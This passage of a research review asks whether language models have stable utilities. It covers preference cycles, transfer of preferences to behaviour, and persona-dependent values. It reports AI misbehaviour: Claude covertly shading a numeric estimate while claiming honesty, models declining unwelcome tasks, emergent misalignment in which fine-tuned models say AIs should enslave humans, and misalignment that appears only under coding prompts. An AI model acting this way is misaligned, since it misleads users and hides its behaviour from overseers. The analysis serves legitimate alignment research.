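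The NeurIPS version moves the exchange rates from the main text to an appendix and does not add a test with a neutral answer. Its conclusion drops the word "genuine" from the first version's phrase "genuine internal utilities". Elsewhere it makes a stronger claim than the first version, presenting the work as the first to establish that language models have meaningful values in the decision-theoretic sense.

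### One noisy ordering or several

The Thurstonian fit assumes that a model has a single ordering of outcomes and that random noise explains any departures from it. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, propose that a model may instead have several orderings and follow a different one on different occasions. Suppose the travel assistant follows one of three orderings of flights A, B and C, with equal probability each time:

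- A, then B, then C
- B, then C, then A
- C, then A, then B

Suppose a model makes each choice using one of three orderings, picked at random with equal probability: A, B, C; B, C, A; or C, A, B. It chooses A over B two-thirds of the time, because A comes before B in the first and third orderings. It also chooses B over C two-thirds of the time, but A over C only one-third of the time. Each ordering is consistent, but the combined choices form a cycle. The Marquis de Condorcet described the same paradox in majority voting in the eighteenth century.

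The researchers tested seven open-weight models on four tasks with 50 items each. The models judged which of two jokes was funnier, which of two people a runaway car should hit (a dilemma from an online experiment called the Moral Machine), which of two American cities had more people, and which of two isotopes had the longer half-life. Every pair appeared in both orders and under four versions of the prompt.

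Chawla and colleagues tested for strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if a model picks A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, it picks A over C at least as often as the larger of those two frequencies. The three-ordering assistant should choose A over C at least two-thirds of the time but does so only one-third of the time, a shortfall of one-third. They averaged such shortfalls over all triples and compared the result with the averages from 1,000 simulated data sets, in which a single score for each item, plus noise, determined the choices. The real shortfalls were larger in nearly all cases, even when the researchers analyzed one prompt and one order at a time. The excess was mostly small, with a median between 0.02 and 9 percentage points depending on the model and task.

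They conclude that no single ordering can explain the choices under any model with independent and identically distributed noise. Identically distributed noise is a substantial restriction, and the fit in *Utility Engineering* does not obey it. In that fit each outcome has its own variance, which allows strong transitivity to fail even when there is only one ordering. Give A a mean of 2 and a variance of 15.5, B a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.5, and C a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.5. Then

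| Choice | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | Φ(1/4) | 60% |
| B over C | Φ(1/1) | 84% |
| A over C | Φ(2/4) | 69% |

Strong transitivity requires at least 84 per cent in the last row. The model falls short because its valuation of A is uncertain, perhaps due to a vague description, not because it ranks the three outcomes inconsistently. Chawla and colleagues write that all random utility models, including Thurstone's, satisfy strong transitivity, but this holds only for versions with equal variances. Their simulation is approximate in another way, because it makes the chance of a win depend on the difference between two items' average win rates. In a model with one underlying score per item, that difference does not exactly determine the chance of a win.

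The unequal-variance fit does rule out majority cycles. Φ exceeds one half exactly when the first outcome has the higher mean, so majority choices must follow the order of the means. A cycle too strong to be sampling error would refute the fit, whatever the variances. Chawla and colleagues give an example from GPT-OSS 20B on the Moral Machine task. The model chose to hit a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured hitting the old woman rather than the athlete. However, their main results measure shortfalls from strong transitivity, which do not show how common such cycles are.

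*Utility Engineering* suggests that about one in forty triples of outcomes forms a preference cycle for GPT-4o, but the outcomes it compares differ so much that most comparisons are easy. A set of fifty jokes contains far more pairs that are hard to rank. The two sets of results are compatible if models' preferences are stable between very different outcomes and much less stable between similar ones.

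### Fitting a mixture of orderings

To look for separate orderings, Chawla and colleagues fitted a mixture model. On each occasion the language model follows ordering k with probability π_k. It then picks item i over item j with probability

α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) / (1 + exp(−[θ_ik − θ_jk])),

where θ_ik is the score of item i in ordering k, and α_k is the chance that the model ignores the scores and tosses a coin. The fit allows up to five orderings. The researchers summarize the result as an effective number of orderings, which is 1 if a single ordering has all the weight and 2 if two share it equally. On pairs left out of the fitting, the mixture predicted choices at least as well as a single ordering in the majority of cases. The largest gains came on the half-life and Moral Machine tasks.

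If switching between orderings caused the failures of transitivity, the models with the largest failures should tend to have the most orderings. The published figures do not show this clearly. The size of a model's failures here is the median excess over the simulation, with prompt and order held fixed.

| Model and task | Effective number of orderings | Excess shortfall |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B, Moral Machine | 1.00 | 3.3 points |
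| OLMo 3 7B, half-lives | 1.00 | 7.7 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B, jokes | 2.00 | 1.2 points |
| GPT-OSS 20B, Moral Machine | 3.86 | 2.6 points |
| DeepSeek-R1 14B, Moral Machine | 4.89 | 7.8 points |

In the first two rows, the mixture model finds just one ordering, yet the choices still violate strong transitivity by more than the simulation allows, so something else must be responsible, possibly unequal variances. On synthetic data, the method accurately recovered up to four orderings but did worse with five, so the last row's estimate of 4.89, under a limit of five, may be inaccurate. Chawla and colleagues also acknowledge that errors correlated across comparisons could look like separate orderings.

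Some of the orderings seem to come from confused beliefs. Two of DeepSeek-R1 14B's orderings, with a combined weight of 41 per cent, ranked Denver as the third-largest of the 50 cities, while its dominant ordering ranked Denver 41st, and no difference in values could explain that. The same could happen with preferences between outcomes. If an assistant sometimes believes the Frankfurt connection is risky and sometimes believes it is safe, its bookings will look as if they came from two utility functions even if it has only one.

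A model can also lack a single ordering even when its choices contain no cycles. Suppose the assistant ranks the flights A, B, C on 60 per cent of occasions and C, B, A on the other 40 per cent. It then prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each with a probability of 60 per cent. These choices contain no majority cycle and satisfy strong transitivity. A utility function fitted to them would imply a mild preference for A, although the assistant has a definite ranking every time, and 40 per cent of the time that ranking is the reverse of the fitted one. GPT-4o's average confidence of 90 per cent limits how often this can happen across the outcomes in *Utility Engineering*, but it could still happen within a small group of contested outcomes.

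A user with the first ranking would find this assistant aligned on some occasions and as badly misaligned as possible on others. Comparing the fitted utility with hers would suggest only that the assistant roughly shared her preferences. How much harm this does depends on whether an ordering lasts for a whole conversation or changes from one answer to the next. Both experiments drew their answers independently, so their results don't show which happens. An evaluator could find out by asking the model for several comparisons within one conversation and checking whether its answers fit a single ordering better than answers from separate conversations do.

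## Whether fitted utilities predict behaviour in other settings

Evaluators fit a utility function to a model's answers about hypothetical outcomes to predict what the model will do when it books flights or gives advice. A utility function that describes only those answers can't serve as U in a definition of alignment, because the definition covers everything the agent does. Several studies from 2026 tested whether preferences carry over to other settings, and their results depend heavily on which behaviour they measured.

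### Preferred outcomes as incentives

In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) fitted a utility function to each of seven language models, using its forced choices about political policies and about saving the lives of animals or of people of different religions and nationalities. The fitted functions predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. Zhou and Ackerman then offered each model outcomes it had ranked highly, as a prize for good work.

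Each model then wrote essays, grant-proposal abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations from Chinese. The researchers told it that each piece was a competition entry and that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if it won. The outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking in one version and from the bottom third in the other. Three other language models judged which entry was better without seeing the prize. The table shows this comparison and three others on the same tasks, leaving out ties.

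| Comparison | Share won by the first | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6 |
| Instruction to make the utmost effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8 |
| "World-class" role against "skilled" role | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7 |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3 |

The preferred outcome did not produce a reliable advantage in any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the effort instruction did in 25. The models could therefore produce better work, and the judges could detect it. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model.

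### What a null effect on quality can show

Two results count against the explanation that a better prize did not improve the models' work because they were already doing their best. Essays written under the effort instruction beat those written under the ordinary prompt, so the models had room to improve. Essays written for the high-utility prize won only 48.6 per cent of the time against that same ordinary prompt. Letting the models reason before writing did not change the result.

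Even so, some expected-utility maximizers would put equal effort into both prizes. Suppose writing well does not lower the model's utility. It should then write its best essay whether the prize is saving one giraffe or sixty people, since either is better than nothing. Such a model could not improve when told to try harder, unless the instruction changed its prediction of what the judges would favour. That may have happened here, since the effort instruction made essays 17 words longer on average and incident reports 66 words longer, and the judges tended to favour longer entries.

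A prize that the model would rather not see awarded is a better test, because a maximizer should then try to lose. The models wrote worse when winning would fund something harmful. Zhou and Ackerman chose these outcomes because training had probably taught models to oppose them, rather than taking them from each model's ranking. We would still expect this result if dislike of an outcome affected effort, but a trained habit of withholding help from harmful projects would also explain it.

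The fitted rankings can't show which outcomes a model considers worse than no change, since adding a constant to every utility leaves its choices the same. Saving one cockroach and a nationwide abortion ban both rank near the bottom for most of the models, but the ban might be a reason to write badly, while saving a cockroach hardly would be. An experiment that used only outcomes each model ranked below "no change" would provide better evidence about motivation.

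Zhou and Ackerman report that in earlier work by Slama and colleagues, *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026), models' donation advice and refusals matched their preferences, but the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. People can show a similar pattern. A conscientious translator may turn down clients she dislikes but take equal care over every text she translates.

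### Preferences in estimates and advice

In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of models' preferences in answers that should not depend on them. In one task, a user asks for an accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that, because of a bet with a friend, money will go to a good cause if the estimate exceeds a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Another version of the prompt reverses the rule. Most models gave different estimates under the two rules.

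In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 needed an estimate below 40 million to send the money to the good cause. In its reasoning, the estimate fell from 54 million to 52.6, 48, 41 and then 36 million, while the model repeatedly claimed to be giving an honest answer. The researchers call it covert value leakage when a model's values influence its answer against the user's wishes and the model doesn't disclose this. Qwen and Gemini models more often acknowledged that they were aiming for the donation to the good cause.

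The giraffe task does not test whether a fitted utility predicts behaviour in other settings, because the researchers inferred the models' values from the biased answers themselves. Their experiment on leisure activities comes closer to testing this. They first asked models which activities they preferred. In a separate conversation, they asked the models to choose at random between two activities for an undecided user. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models more often chose the activities they preferred, even when they could use a clock to randomise. Preferences measured in one setting therefore predicted behaviour in another, where the user had asked for a random choice.

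In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. This seems to conflict with Zhou and Ackerman's null result. One difference is that the purpose of the transfer is to pay the recipient, whereas the essay prize has nothing to do with the essay. Preferences may also affect persistence more than they affect writing quality. Betley and colleagues do not claim that models pursue these values robustly outside their evaluations.

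Value leakage also makes it harder to separate an assistant's beliefs from its goals. When a user considering an investment asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the investment was in Anthropic, their developer, than if it was in OpenAI. An assistant's preferences might likewise influence its answer when an evaluator asks for the odds of a missed connection. The assistant could be an expected-utility maximizer that has accurate beliefs but reports them strategically. Or its preferences could have altered the estimate itself, in which case it does not fit Savage's model, where probabilities do not depend on what the agent wants.

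### Choosing which task to do

*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty models, which chose between tasks and then had to start work on the one they chose. One experiment offered a shorter and a longer version of the same task. At the same output length, models usually chose the shorter version more often for tedious work, such as sorting words alphabetically, than for creative work, such as writing metaphors.

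In another experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. A typical model's fitted scores implied that it would pick a question from its highest-scoring category over one from its lowest-scoring category about 97 per cent of the time. For nearly all models, "leisure" questions scored highest. The researchers had used a language model to write these questions so that the answers would resemble what models write when free to write anything. Models also avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome.

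The result for leisure questions suggests that behaviour in one setting, free writing, predicts behaviour in another, task choice. But the leisure questions were synthetic, while the rest of the main set came from Quora users. Since the models also preferred well-written questions, their apparent preference for leisure may partly reflect a preference for polished prompts.

Wang and colleagues regard the choices as revealed preferences because the model has to do the work it picks. This requirement burdens a person, who gets bored and tired, but it is less clear that it burdens a language model. Comparing the same choices with and without the work would show whether the requirement matters. Either way, the choices Wang and colleagues measured matter in practice, because an assistant that can decline or postpone requests will make similar ones.

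### Predicting choices and explaining them

Freedman and Toni (2026), in *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, tested whether models know what drives their choices. Their models chose between two drugs, policies or pieces of software, each described by four attributes at a low, medium or high level. The researchers fitted a logistic regression to each model's choices:

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + Σ β_f × d_f,

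where p is the probability of choosing option A, d_f is A's lead over B on attribute f, and β_f is the weight of that attribute. Apart from the constant, this is an additive utility function over the attributes.

The regression predicted 80.4 per cent of the models' choices on new pairs. The models also named the attribute that had mattered most, but they agreed with the regression only 61 per cent of the time. Freedman and Toni take this as evidence that models have a limited ability to report what drives their decisions.

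The regression's errors could explain part of the mismatch. The regression identifies the attribute that most favours the option it predicts. When it predicts the wrong option, that attribute normally favours the option the model rejected, so the model is unlikely to name it. Wrong predictions make up about 20 per cent of cases, so they could account for about half of the 39 per cent mismatch. The rest is still large enough to make a model's stated reasons an unreliable substitute for a fitted utility.

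### Estimating preferences and errors together

If a utility fails to predict behaviour in a new setting, the agent's preferences may have changed, or it may have made different mistakes. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate preferences and mistakes together. Their models played three games with a scripted partner whose rule they knew. The players could contribute to a public good, pay to avoid a collective loss, or draw on a shared resource that might collapse. Up to a constant factor, the fitted utility is

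U = θ_m × [(1 − θ_a) × X + θ_a × Y] − θ_eq × |X − Y| + θ_env × E,

where X is the model's payoff, Y is its partner's and E is the environmental outcome. The weights θ_m, θ_eq and θ_env apply to money, inequality and the environment, and θ_a is the share of the monetary weight that goes to the partner.

Suppose each token contributed to the public good returns 0.4 tokens to the contributor and 0.8 to the partner. A player who cares only about its own payoff loses 0.6 per token, so it contributes nothing. If the player cares only about the two players' payoffs and θ_a is 0.5, contributing a token is worth 0.5 × 0.8 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.1, so it contributes. When the benefits arrive in later rounds, a player might also contribute little because it fails to plan ahead. The model therefore allows for short-sighted planning, discounting, a habit of repeating the last action, imprecise choices and random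 lapses.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result that behaviour alone cannot separate goals from errors still applies to this method. The method restricts the possible errors to a short list and requires the player to favour actions with higher utility, which rules out a player that reliably chooses what is worst for its own goals. Abels and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not establish a unique separation.

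They compared utilities fitted to the games with utilities fitted to 15 choice tasks, most of them established in behavioural economics. In those tasks, Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B valued their own and their partner's payoffs about equally. In the games, they gave almost no weight to the partner's payoff and less weight to the environment. Even in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, they earned more for themselves than the utilities from the choice tasks predicted. Poor planning therefore cannot fully explain the gap.

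Predictions from one game to another were more successful. The researchers gave the models instructions describing 23 preference profiles, fitted the utilities and errors in one game, and used them to predict choices in another. The predictions were usually at least as accurate as a benchmark that used the assigned preferences and assumed optimal play. This is good evidence that instructed priorities carry over between similar games, but weaker evidence that a model has stable priorities of its own.

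Some of the fitted weights also changed considerably between games. When told to care only about the environment, the models had an average environmental weight of 0.985 in the collective-loss game and 0.423 in the shared-resource game. They may have followed the instruction less closely in the second game. But restraint in that game can also raise a player's own earnings, so it may be harder to infer the player's motives from its choices.

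### Errors as bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, approach consistency through repeated attempts at the same task. They ask whether a model's failures look like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal or like a "hot mess" that serves no goal. Their starting point is the decomposition

error = bias² + variance.

Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 for a model that always gives the same wrong answer, and 1 for a model whose answers vary but average out to the correct one.

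The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions, software repairs and questions about safety, usually with at least 30 attempts per question. Error-incoherence was higher on questions that led to longer reasoning. Since harder questions also tend to take longer, they compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with above-median reasoning length were more incoherent but about as accurate. However, giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced incoherence in all but Sonnet 4. Unusually long reasoning may therefore be a sign that a model is having difficulty rather than the cause of its inconsistent answers.

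Larger Qwen3 models were less incoherent on easy questions and more incoherent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate an algorithm that minimizes a mathematical function. Making these networks larger reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

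A higher score can simply mean that a model has become better at a task it used to fail every time. For the software repairs, the researchers scored each unit test as pass or fail. If a model passes a test with probability q, then

error = 1 − q, bias² = (1 − q)², and variance = q(1 − q),

so variance divided by error is q. A model that improves from never passing the test to passing half the time goes from 0 to 50 per cent incoherent. This says nothing about whether its goals have become less stable. The main multiple-choice results use a different formula, for which this identity does not hold exactly.

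### Inconsistent relative to which goal

Hägele and colleagues conclude that when advanced AI systems fail at complex tasks, their failures will probably not correspond to the pursuit of any stable goal. The paper's decomposition of error into bias and variance does not establish this, because it measures both relative to the task the researchers assigned.

Suppose a user wants a direct flight, but the assistant's only goal is to finish quickly, so it always books the first flight listed. If the direct flight is listed first in half of the searches, the assistant fails half the time and has an error-incoherence of 50 per cent, even though it never makes a mistake relative to its own goal. A saboteur that varied its errors to avoid detection would also look incoherent. Conversely, an assistant that shares the user's goals could make the same mistake every time because its timetable is outdated.

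The results do count against some kinds of misaligned goal, such as a fixed preference for one wrong answer. But multiple-choice questions and unit tests are unlikely to elicit any goal other than giving the right answer. Hägele and colleagues recognize that bias has to be measured against a target, and for open-ended safety questions they measured only how much the answers varied. They also believe the training objectives for their tasks closely matched what people intended. They worry that bias would come to dominate as models became more capable if the objective were badly specified.

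The share of error due to variance also depends on how many decisions we consider together. Suppose an assistant overspends by an average of $1 per booking, with a standard deviation of $3. Variance then accounts for 9/(1 + 9), or 90 per cent, of the expected squared error in one booking. Over 100 independent bookings, the average overspend is $100 and the standard deviation is $30, so variance accounts for only 900/(10,000 + 900), or about 8 per cent. A slight preference for expensive flights could therefore look like noise in each booking and still account for most of the total overspend. Errors within one long task may not be independent, since an early mistake can lead to others.

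### Coherence and capability

The claims that coherence increases with capability and that it sometimes decreases can both be true, because the studies measure coherence differently.

| Study | Measure of incoherence | Result for more capable or larger models |
|---|---|---|
| Mazeika and colleagues | cycles in choices between described outcomes | fewer cycles |
| Wang and colleagues | cycles in choices between questions or occupational tasks | fewer cycles |
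| Hägele and colleagues | variance as a share of error | lower on easy questions, higher on the hardest |

Some of the improvement in Wang and colleagues' study occurs because weaker models often choose an option for its position in the prompt. Excluding models with a strong position bias weakened the correlation between capability and cycles on the Quora questions from −0.67 to −0.60. On the occupational tasks it was only −0.25 and not statistically significant. Wang and colleagues prefer the results for all models, since a choice that depends on position is incoherent whatever its cause. Including every model is reasonable for testing whether a utility function fits the choices, but it makes the results less persuasive as evidence that more capable models have better-organized preferences, because those models may simply have stopped favouring one position.

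Hägele and colleagues measure the share of a model's error that comes from variance, and this share can rise even when the model becomes more consistent. If a small model has a squared bias of 0.40 and a variance of 0.20, variance makes up a third of its error. A larger model with a squared bias of 0.05 and a variance of 0.10 has half the variance, but variance makes up two-thirds of its error. Testing for cycles measures a different property, whether a model's choices are compatible with one another. A model whose choices contain no cycles can still be bad at carrying out a long task.

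Researchers could make a more direct comparison by fitting a utility function to a model's choices between outcomes, then giving the model long tasks that could produce those outcomes. They could calculate bias and variance relative to both the assigned goal and the outcome that the fitted utility ranks highest. If the model's errors looked random relative to the assigned goal but consistently led to outcomes the model had ranked highly, the fitted utility would have predicted behaviour that the assigned goal did not.

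## Which agent the utility belongs to: the weights, the persona or the deployed system

When a utility function fitted in one setting fails to predict behaviour in another, the two settings may involve different agents. Anyone applying a definition of alignment must therefore decide which agent it refers to. With a language model there are several candidates, because the same weights can produce many characters, support thousands of simultaneous conversations and form part of a larger product.

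### Candidates for the agent

Philosophers face the same choice when they ask where a language model's beliefs and desires would reside, if it has any. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews their answers. David Chalmers rejects the weights, the seemingly obvious candidate, partly because they behave too differently across contexts to be described coherently. A particular piece of hardware is no better a candidate, since one processor may handle many conversations and a conversation may move between data centres.

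A smaller candidate is the virtual instance, which is the model as it runs on a single conversation, whatever the hardware. Something like a goal can belong to a virtual instance because the model stores intermediate results for each token and reuses them later, and some of these results work like plans. When a user asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" became active before the line began. If another model took over halfway through the line, it would have the text but not the stored plan, and might end on "habit" instead.

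Beckmann and Butlin add the persona as a candidate, meaning a stable character with broadly coherent beliefs, values and traits. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) similarly requires a persona to have consistent values but not consistent behaviour, so a person who writes formally at work and casually to friends has only one persona.

Users deal with a deployed system, which combines the weights with a system prompt (the operator's standing instructions), tools, memory and often many copies. Its behaviour can depend heavily on one part. In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) had groups of five AI agents share a resource that they could exhaust. Four of the agents could manage it sustainably. None of the 15 groups lasted the full 12 months when the fifth agent came from a model fine-tuned on documents that portrayed AI users as exploitative, but 14 of 15 lasted when the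 documents portrayed users as helping others. Nobody could have predicted this difference from the utilities of the other four agents.

### Simulators and characters

In pretraining, a language model learns to continue text, much of it by or about people. In 2022 the pseudonymous writer janus proposed that such a model is best understood as a simulator, which can produce a vast range of characters without being any of them. Murray Shanahan and colleagues similarly described chatbots as engaging in role play in 2023. By analogy, the same laws of physics govern a person carrying out a plan and a rock rolling downhill, and nobody attributes the person's goals to the laws. If a model is a simulator in this sense, only its characters could have utility functions.

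Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) propose in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, that pretraining teaches a model to simulate many personas and that later training refines one of them, the Assistant. In their view, the Assistant's traits then largely determine how the product behaves, and training a model to give reply y to request x makes the Assistant more like the sort of character who would say y in response to x.

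*R²A* (2026) expresses this view as a formula. In simplified form, a model's probability of giving reply y to request x is

P(y | x) = Σ q(z | x) × P(y | x, z), summed over personas z.

Here q(z | x) is the chance that the request and its context call up persona z, and P(y | x, z) is the chance that this persona gives reply y. The network need not compute the two separately. A utility function for a persona could help explain P(y | x, z), but it would not explain q(z | x).

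### One set of weights under two prompts

Suppose a travel agency and an airline deploy the same weights. In their system prompts, the agency instructs the model to book whatever suits the traveller, and the airline instructs it to act as a sales agent and raise revenue. The traveller has the same utilities as in the Oslo example, and the Frankfurt connection fails 10 per cent of the time. The model books the Frankfurt ticket under the agency's prompt, and the utilities fitted to its bookings match hers. Under the airline's prompt it books the direct flight, which again lowers her expected utility by 0.15, and its fitted utilities rise with the ticket price.

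A single utility function for the weights can represent both booking patterns only if each outcome includes the prompt, but including context this way could make the function merely a record of behaviour. Pooling equal numbers of bookings from the two companies would make the weights look indifferent between the flights, much as a mixture of preference orderings can look like indifference.

A persona-level definition gives clearer results. The agency's assistant is aligned with the traveller and the sales agent is not. The sales agent may be perfectly aligned with the airline, though, so the choice of agent can also change who counts as the principal. However, a good result for the agency's assistant does not show how easily the sales agent could appear in the agency's product, for instance after the model reads instructions hidden in a web page.

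If the definition applies to the agency's whole system, the result depends on parts outside the network. Switching to an unreliable timetable service could raise the traveller's regret without changing a single weight. Under a regret definition, the choice of agent determines the states in which the bound must hold:

| Agent | States the definition covers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | every text the network could receive | they include roles with incompatible utilities |
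| Persona | texts that call up that persona | another persona may appear |
| Single conversation | the course of one exchange | the persona may change partway through |
| Deployed system | texts that can arise with its prompts, tools and memory | the result may change whenever a part does |

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured a conflict of this kind in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had models choose which of two tasks to complete and fitted utilities to the choices, first with no persona prompt and then with prompts for other characters. In Gemma-3-27B, the utilities of an "evil" persona had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's. The two sets of preferences are closer to unrelated than to opposite, but neither can be used to predict the other.

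The researchers also trained a linear probe to predict the Assistant's utilities from the network's activations. Under the evil prompt, the probe's scores had a correlation of +0.243 with the evil persona's utilities. A probe that detected only what the Assistant likes should have had a correlation no higher than −0.146. The observed correlation is still weak, accounting for about 6 per cent of the variance, and their steering experiment is more persuasive. When the network chose between two tasks, they added the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracted it from those for the other. Across six persona prompts, moving from the strongest steering against a task to the strongest steering towards it raised the network's chance of choosing it from about 5 to about 95 per cent.

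These results suggest that Gemma's weights contain a shared mechanism for evaluating tasks, which gives different values depending on the persona. Gilg and colleagues found no clear sign of an underlying preference common to all the personas. Such a shared mechanism may not exist in every model. Steering along the probe's direction had no similar effect in the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, and probes did not transfer between that model's Assistant and a version fine-tuned to be sadistic.

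A prompt may also change the role the Assistant plays without changing its values. Beckmann and Butlin cite work in which an assistant playing Voldemort still refused harmful requests, while a model that had taken on the character more deeply did not. Utilities fitted to the sales agent's bookings might similarly describe only a role, while the Assistant's own values still determine what it refuses to do.

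### Emergent misalignment

Training can change a model's character even when nobody intends it to. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks in which every reply contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time on new tasks. It also gave misaligned answers to 20 per cent of a selected set of questions unrelated to coding, such as claiming that AIs should enslave humans or offering illegal advice. The original GPT-4o gave none. With the more capable GPT-4.1, the rate of misaligned answers was about 50 per cent.

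Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the assistant's apparent intent matters, not just the content of its replies. The effect does not require earlier training as an assistant, since a model that had only been pretrained also gave misaligned answers after learning to write insecure code. However, they had to pose their questions to that model inside a coding task, which made it harder to distinguish misalignment from more insecure code.

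Other narrow training data produce the same result. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that incorrect advice in several domains caused more misalignment in GPT-4o than insecure code did. Marks and colleagues recount that the researchers also found a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern in GPT-4o's activations that appears on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening this feature increased misalignment, and weakening it reduced misalignment.

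### A different persona or a changed utility

The control in which users ask for insecure code is good evidence for the persona explanation. Marks and colleagues compare fine-tuning to updating beliefs about who is speaking. Suppose a model initially assigns a 1 per cent chance to the assistant being malicious. Suppose also that, without being asked, malicious assistants write insecure code half the time and competent ones 1 per cent of the time. One insecure reply then raises the chance of malice to 34 per cent, and two raise it to 96 per cent. If the user has asked for insecure code, both kinds of assistant would write it, so the reply is no evidence of malice.

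Taken literally, this calculation implies that after 6,000 insecure replies the model's probability that the assistant is malicious should be effectively 1, yet GPT-4o still answered 80 per cent of the questions without misalignment. Marks and colleagues consider a strict version of the comparison too strong. The 20 per cent rate alone also cannot separate q from P(y | x, z), because different mixtures of personas could produce it. A malicious persona might appear in a fifth of conversations and always give misaligned answers, or appear in two-fifths and give them half the time.

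The results are even harder to explain by a single changed utility function for the weights. The models gave misaligned answers more often when asked to answer in the form of Python code, but a preference about AIs enslaving humans should not depend on the format of the answer. The models also typically still refused explicitly harmful requests, which is odd if they had come to value harm. (It is also odd for a thoroughly malicious persona, unless such requests tend to elicit the Assistant persona.) Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as diffuse and not directed at a goal.

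Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, argue that a switch of persona is only part of the explanation. They had versions of four models play 100 characters and answer each question in a morality questionnaire ten times per character. After insecure-code training, GPT-4o gave the lowest or highest possible rating 73 per cent of the time, compared with 19 per cent before training and 48 per cent after secure-code training. A measure of how consistently the characters answered repeated questions fell by 75 per cent on average after insecure-code training, but it also fell by 60 per cent after secure-code training, so fine-tuning of any kind seems to cause much of the drop. These results show that the models became worse at playing characters, but they don't establish that this causes the misaligned answers.

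Misaligned behaviour could also come from changed beliefs. In experiments by Kumar and colleagues, a Qwen model trained on documents about exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78 per cent of harmless requests, compared with at most 2 per cent for the other versions, and its alignment ratings fell. In a game where players could return money sent to them, it sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of exploiting others and $7.19 to a random device with the same record. Keeping the model's activations close to the Assistant's usual range left the differences in beliefs and trust largely intact. The model may have remained the Assistant but come to believe that people would exploit it. That does not explain the results with insecure code, where the training data did not describe users, but a lower alignment rating is not enough to show that a model's values have changed.

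On balance, emergent misalignment is better described as a changed mixture of personas, which the model plays less consistently, than as a changed utility function. Both descriptions can be true of the Assistant, depending on how we define it. If the Assistant is whichever character answers by default, its utilities may have changed, but if we define it by its original values, another character has sometimes replaced it. The second definition makes it too easy to call the Assistant aligned, because an analyst can attribute every harmful reply to some other persona.

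### How stable the Assistant is

The Assistant should be identifiable by something other than good behaviour if it is to count as an agent in its own right. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) offers a possible marker. The researchers prompted three models to play 275 character types and averaged the activations for each type. According to Beckmann and Butlin, the main direction of variation in all three models ran from assistant-like roles such as teacher and librarian to roles such as ghost and demon. Base models, which have had only pretraining, became more helpful and agreeable when steered in the assistant's direction, so later training seems to build on a kind of character the models had already learned.

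The Assistant also seems hard to displace. In one test, the model drifted away from the assistant end of the axis and claimed to be conscious only after a conversation kept pressing it to examine its own experience. Holding its activations near that end prevented the claims, which is evidence that the axis plays a causal role. But the drift shows that ordinary conversation can replace the Assistant without any change to the weights.

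In a small experiment, Beckmann and Butlin tested what sustains the new character. They took a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted and edited only the stored results for its own earlier replies, moving them towards the assistant end. Without the edit, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" in all ten trials, and with the edit it called itself a language model in all ten. The conversation before these answers read the same in both cases, so an evaluator who treats the Assistant as a stable agent can't tell from the transcript alone whether it is still present.

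Standard tests can also miss a second character. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) reports fine-tuning DeepSeek-V3.1 on mixtures of insecure code and helpful, honest and harmless replies. The models appeared aligned in a standard evaluation at every proportion of insecure code. With a system prompt about coding, they gave misaligned answers, and did so more often as that proportion rose. A utility function fitted without that prompt would describe only the character that passed the test. It may be possible to find such gaps in advance. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues report in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that a model's activations on test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict its alignment scores on those questions afterwards.

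The Assistant persona is stable enough to make its preferences worth measuring, but because its stability is limited, those preferences don't describe everything the weights might do.

### Agency outside the Assistant

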